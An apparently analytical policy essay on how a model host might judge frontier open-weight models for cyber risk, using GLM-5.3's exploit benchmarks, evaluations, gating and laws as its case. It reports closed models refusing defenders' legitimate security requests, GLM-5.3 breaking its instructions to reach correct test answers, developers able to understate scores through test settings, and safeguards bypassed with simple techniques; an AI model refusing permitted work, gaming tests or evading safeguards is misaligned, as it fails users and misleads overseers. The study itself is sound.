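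Compute has real advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, nobody has to coax a model into writing an exploit, and rewriting the model card doesn't change the number. A common estimate for a model's main training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and T is the number of tokens in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

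GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token. Z.ai has not disclosed its training data. It did report 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5, an earlier model of nearly the same dimensions, and if GLM-5.3's base model used as many, the estimate is

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24.

This estimate is about two-thirds of the EU's threshold and one-fifteenth of California's. It leaves out post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant, and GLM-5.3 had a great deal of it. Post-training would have to add about half as much compute again for the model to cross the EU's threshold, and nearly fourteen times as much to cross California's.

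Compute is a poor measure of GLM-5.3's cyber ability. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since the two share a base model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2%, though it has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3. A host that judged cyber risk by size would have wrongly considered Kimi K3 the more dangerous of the two.

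California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this kind of objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a compute threshold. He warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. GLM-5.3 is not small, but the objection broadly applies to it.

Training compute is more useful for choosing which models to test. Almost none of the three million models on Hugging Face come near 10^24 training operations, so even a low threshold would leave few to test. A host can't read training compute from a model file, but it can read the parameter count, which Hugging Face already displays.

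### What an exploit score counts

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model works through stages that start with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and end with arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

Z.ai's 54.4% counts partial progress and combines the model's best progress on each flaw across three versions of the setup, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The gap between the two models is well within what chance would produce, so they are about level on this test. In a separate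 set of 100 tasks on open-source programs, GLM-5.3 fully hijacked the program in 4, Mythos Preview in 6, and GLM-5.2 in none.

So 54% and 12% are both correct scores for the same model on ExploitBench, depending on the scoring method. If a host banned models that score above 50% on the benchmark without specifying the method, it would be unclear whether this model was allowed.

The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 shows that a model's treatment under a capability rule can depend heavily on the choice of test. Moonshot opened the model to customers on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The preliminary assessment appeared on July 23 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it completed no exploits. The most capable American models, with their safeguards switched off, completed 20 of 41 on average.

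The institutes also ran Kimi K3 through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it six and seven times out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation is somewhat easier than a real attack because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers built in.

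Kimi K3 would have passed a host's rule with the limit set at complete browser exploits, but failed one with the limit set at finishing the simulated attack even once.

Both results cover only computer security. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, and CAISI found separately that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison. A host worried about biological weapons would need different tests and experts.

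### One model by three measures

A host could also ignore absolute scores and ask how much a model adds to what people can already download. Similarly, the withdrawn export rule did not control closed models less powerful than the best published one.

Suppose, for illustration, that Hugging Face had to decide on GLM-5.3 in August with Kimi K3 already on the site, and tried several lines.

| Measure | GLM-5.3 | Line | Decision |
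|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 6.8 × 10^24, plus post-training | 10^25 | Probably stays |
| Score on ExploitBench | 54.4% | 50% | Refused |
| Advantage over Kimi K3 on ExploitBench | 22.2 points | 10 points | Refused |
| Advantage over Kimi K3 on CyberGym | 4.5 points | 10 points | Stays |

CyberGym measures how well a model finds and triggers flaws in source code. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it and Kimi K3 scored 80%, so the new model added little at finding flaws, though it added a lot at exploiting them. Defenders need to find flaws more than they need to exploit them, so a host could reasonably give more weight to exploitation.

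Comparing a new model with those already hosted is the most sensible of these measures in one respect, because it measures the difference the host's decision makes. If Kimi K3 could already do everything GLM-5.3 can, refusing GLM-5.3 would protect nobody. But the limit can rise with each release. Five releases, each scoring nine points above the previous best, would raise the best score on the site by 45 points without breaking a rule that caps each increase at ten. If the host compares each new model with the best one available anywhere, a single site with lax rules raises the limit for everyone. A host that uses this measure would also need a fixed ceiling.

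### Who runs the test

Developers know their models best and have the hardware to run them. Z.ai seems to have reported its figures honestly, as far as anyone can check. Its table matches the two governments' ExploitBench scores for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 to the nearest point, although Z.ai may have copied published results. Z.ai also describes precautions against cheating, such as deleting the programs' revision history and limiting which websites the model could reach.

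But Z.ai had an incentive to report a high score, because the score advertised its model. If a high score meant that Hugging Face would refuse the upload, developers would have an incentive to report a low one, and they could do it without lying. A developer could test GLM-5.3 at the lowest of its three levels of reasoning effort, or shorten the time limit. On ExploitGym, a collection of hundreds of flaws that programmers have since fixed, GLM-5.3 exploited 105 with a limit of two hours per task and 130 with a limit of six. Any host relying on developers' figures would have to specify the test settings as well as the benchmark.

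Hugging Face could test models for less money than its size suggests, because only a handful of original models a month come near the frontier. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts cost about $460. Finding staff who can design such tests and interpret the results is harder, and Hugging Face would be judging models from companies whose business it wants.

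Government institutes have the staff to test models and some private tests that developers can't train for. However, they can't stop a release and may not get proper access in time. The institutes ran only part of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and its overall rating was based on ExploitBench alone. Companies also test one another's models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Z.ai's model for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. They quote CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so the main claim doesn't depend on a competitor's assessment.

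Using more than one tester would catch different mistakes. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate tests the model broke its instructions to get the right results, so scores can be too high as well as too low.

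### When the tested model changes

As with image models, a test can understate what a frontier model can do. AISI says its setup probably does this slightly, because its staff made no special effort to get the best out of open models. Further training can widen the gap between a model's test results and its abilities.

In June and July, testers found that GLM-5.2 could get only partway through a browser exploit. By August, Z.ai had trained the same base model for longer, and it was writing complete ones. The tests were accurate for the weights Z.ai had released, but anyone else with those weights, a lot of computing power and Z.ai's skill could in principle have made a similar improvement. Few people have all three, which is the best reply to the objection, but some governments do.

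A host could set its limit with a margin for later improvement. GLM-5.3 scored 2.2 times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, so a host that considered a score of 54 dangerous and expected scores to double would set the limit at 27. GLM-5.2 would fall just under that limit, but Kimi K3 would exceed it, even though it had never completed an exploit in the governments' tests. A margin wide enough to be safe would exclude most good open models.

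Testing every derivative of GLM-5.3 would be tedious but possible. Its Hugging Face page lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, whose weights are rounded to take up less memory. Running the network attack on all 40 would cost about $18,000, at $460 each. The quantized copies hardly need the test, because a program can compare their weights with the original's number by number. Fine-tuned versions need it, particularly if their makers trained them on security tasks. Hugging Face counts only derivatives whose makers named the parent model, so testers would have to find unlabelled ones some other way.

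### Delay, gating and refusal

A host must respond when a model exceeds the capability threshold, and the mildest response is to delay release. Z.ai said it delayed its model to strengthen the safeguards and to let security partners work with it first.

The safeguards were a poor use of the time. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models.

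The better reason for a delay is to give defenders a head start. Anthropic says that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models became public. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that it rates critical or high. But somebody then has to write a fix for each flaw, and everyone affected has to install it, so two weeks is a short time. AISI estimates that open models already trail closed ones by four to seven months, so Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened the warning period by an eighth at most.

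A host could impose a longer wait. The developer would upload the weights to a private repository, the host would give testers and software maintainers access, and the weights would become public after, say, 60 days. The host would not have to judge the uploader's motives, and everyone would eventually get the model. But the developer would have to agree to wait, and it could instead publish elsewhere immediately.

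Gating would release the weights only to approved people. It suits frontier weights better than face-swap adapters in one respect, because the people with a strong need for them are mostly in organisations that a host can check. A company can show that it exists and employs security staff. But one approved person can still pass the file on, as happened with the first LLaMA, and a gate on one repository doesn't restrict copies in others. Users have put ungated copies of Meta's gated Llama models on Hugging Face itself, so a host would have to gate every derivative for the restriction to be effective.

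The problem of mirrors is most serious when a host refuses to publish weights. Z.ai has published earlier models on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site that Alibaba runs. If Hugging Face had refused the weights, people would have gone to ModelScope, and Hugging Face could not later have recalled the copies they downloaded.

Frontier weights are harder to pass around than most of the files that moved from Civitai, though. At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Even rounded to half a byte per parameter, it takes up nearly 400 gigabytes, and few people own a machine that can run it. Most people who want to use such a model will pay a company to run it, and that company can keep records and close accounts. Refusing to host the weights would therefore help if it pushed some people from downloads to paid services, even with the weights available elsewhere.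 It would do little against a criminal group that can rent servers.

The people to worry about are those who can rent a server but couldn't break into a browser themselves, because GLM-5.3 helps them most. A skilled attacker could already write exploits, and most amateurs can't run a model this size. Hosts have no estimate of how many people fall between these two groups.

### Lines that move within months

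Any fixed score will soon be out of date. In April, according to Fasano and colleagues, Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. In July, Kimi K3 built no such exploits on ExploitBench, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this as a sign that the alarm over open models might exceed the threat. By late September, Anthropic had found an open model about as capable as Mythos Preview. AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind closed ones for most of 2025, before the gap narrowed.

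One reply is to make the threshold temporary. A threshold that blocks models capable of writing complete browser exploits in August could lapse the next spring, once browsers had better protection and defenders had used similar models on their own code. The host would in effect be delaying these models, and could say so.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that policy should move beyond trying to keep frontier models from attackers. If GLM-5.2 is already enough of a threat, as the title suggests, restricting access from GLM-5.3 onward would come too late. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's restrictions.

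Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the record so far weakens the case for banning them. A Spanish-language article, *GLM-5.3*, reports his observation that by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This does weaken predictions of immediate disaster, but victims often don't know what tools an attacker used, and a model running on a private server leaves no record with its developer. Attackers are already using open tools of some kind, since researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August. Five or six weeks is also a short time to prepare, carry out and trace a serious attack.

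### What defenders would lose

Hugging Face's own breach in July is the best evidence that refusing to host strong models can hinder defenders. Its staff needed GLM-5.2 to investigate after commercial models had refused to help. AISI rated GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open model at the time, so a host that refused any open model setting a new record in cyber tests would have refused it.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its team's security requests, including one to scan the program OpenWorker. Graphistry, which tests models for security work, told Axios in June that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend to people who want a model close to the frontier.

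How much defenders lose depends on where the host draws the line. Reading 17,000 log entries takes patience and a good knowledge of how attacks work, but not the ability to take over a browser. GLM-5.2 did it well even though it couldn't build a complete exploit. A host that refused only models that write complete exploits would have kept GLM-5.2 and excluded GLM-5.3. That line seems defensible, at least for a while.

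A capability rule would still make some defensive work harder. Security teams often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, because managers and software vendors put off fixing flaws that nobody has shown to be exploitable. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too. Verified access through the developer would make up for some of the loss, but it would leave out other defenders, as it left out Hugging Face.

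### Whom the laws bind

None of the laws with compute thresholds requires a host to test or refuse a model that somebody else uploads. The EU's duties fall on the provider, and the Commission's guidelines treat a developer that uploads a model to somebody else's repository as the provider. California and New York regulate companies that train frontier models. Even SB 1047 put its duties on developers and on companies that rent out large computing clusters, not on sites that distribute the models.

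The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would forbid deploying such a system without taking part in the programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The duties fall on developers, but the ban applies to deployment, and a site that offers a model's files for download is arguably deploying it. The bill would probably not have covered GLM-5.3 in any case, because the model's training compute appears to be far below the threshold.

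In August Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be looking for ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. If the administration wanted the rules to cover hosts, it could bar them from publishing very large models until the developer had filed test results with CAISI. Hugging Face would have to check the upload's size and whether the filing existed, which takes minutes, and CAISI would have to judge the results. Z.ai could still publish on ModelScope, but its American customers would have a reason to ask for the filing.
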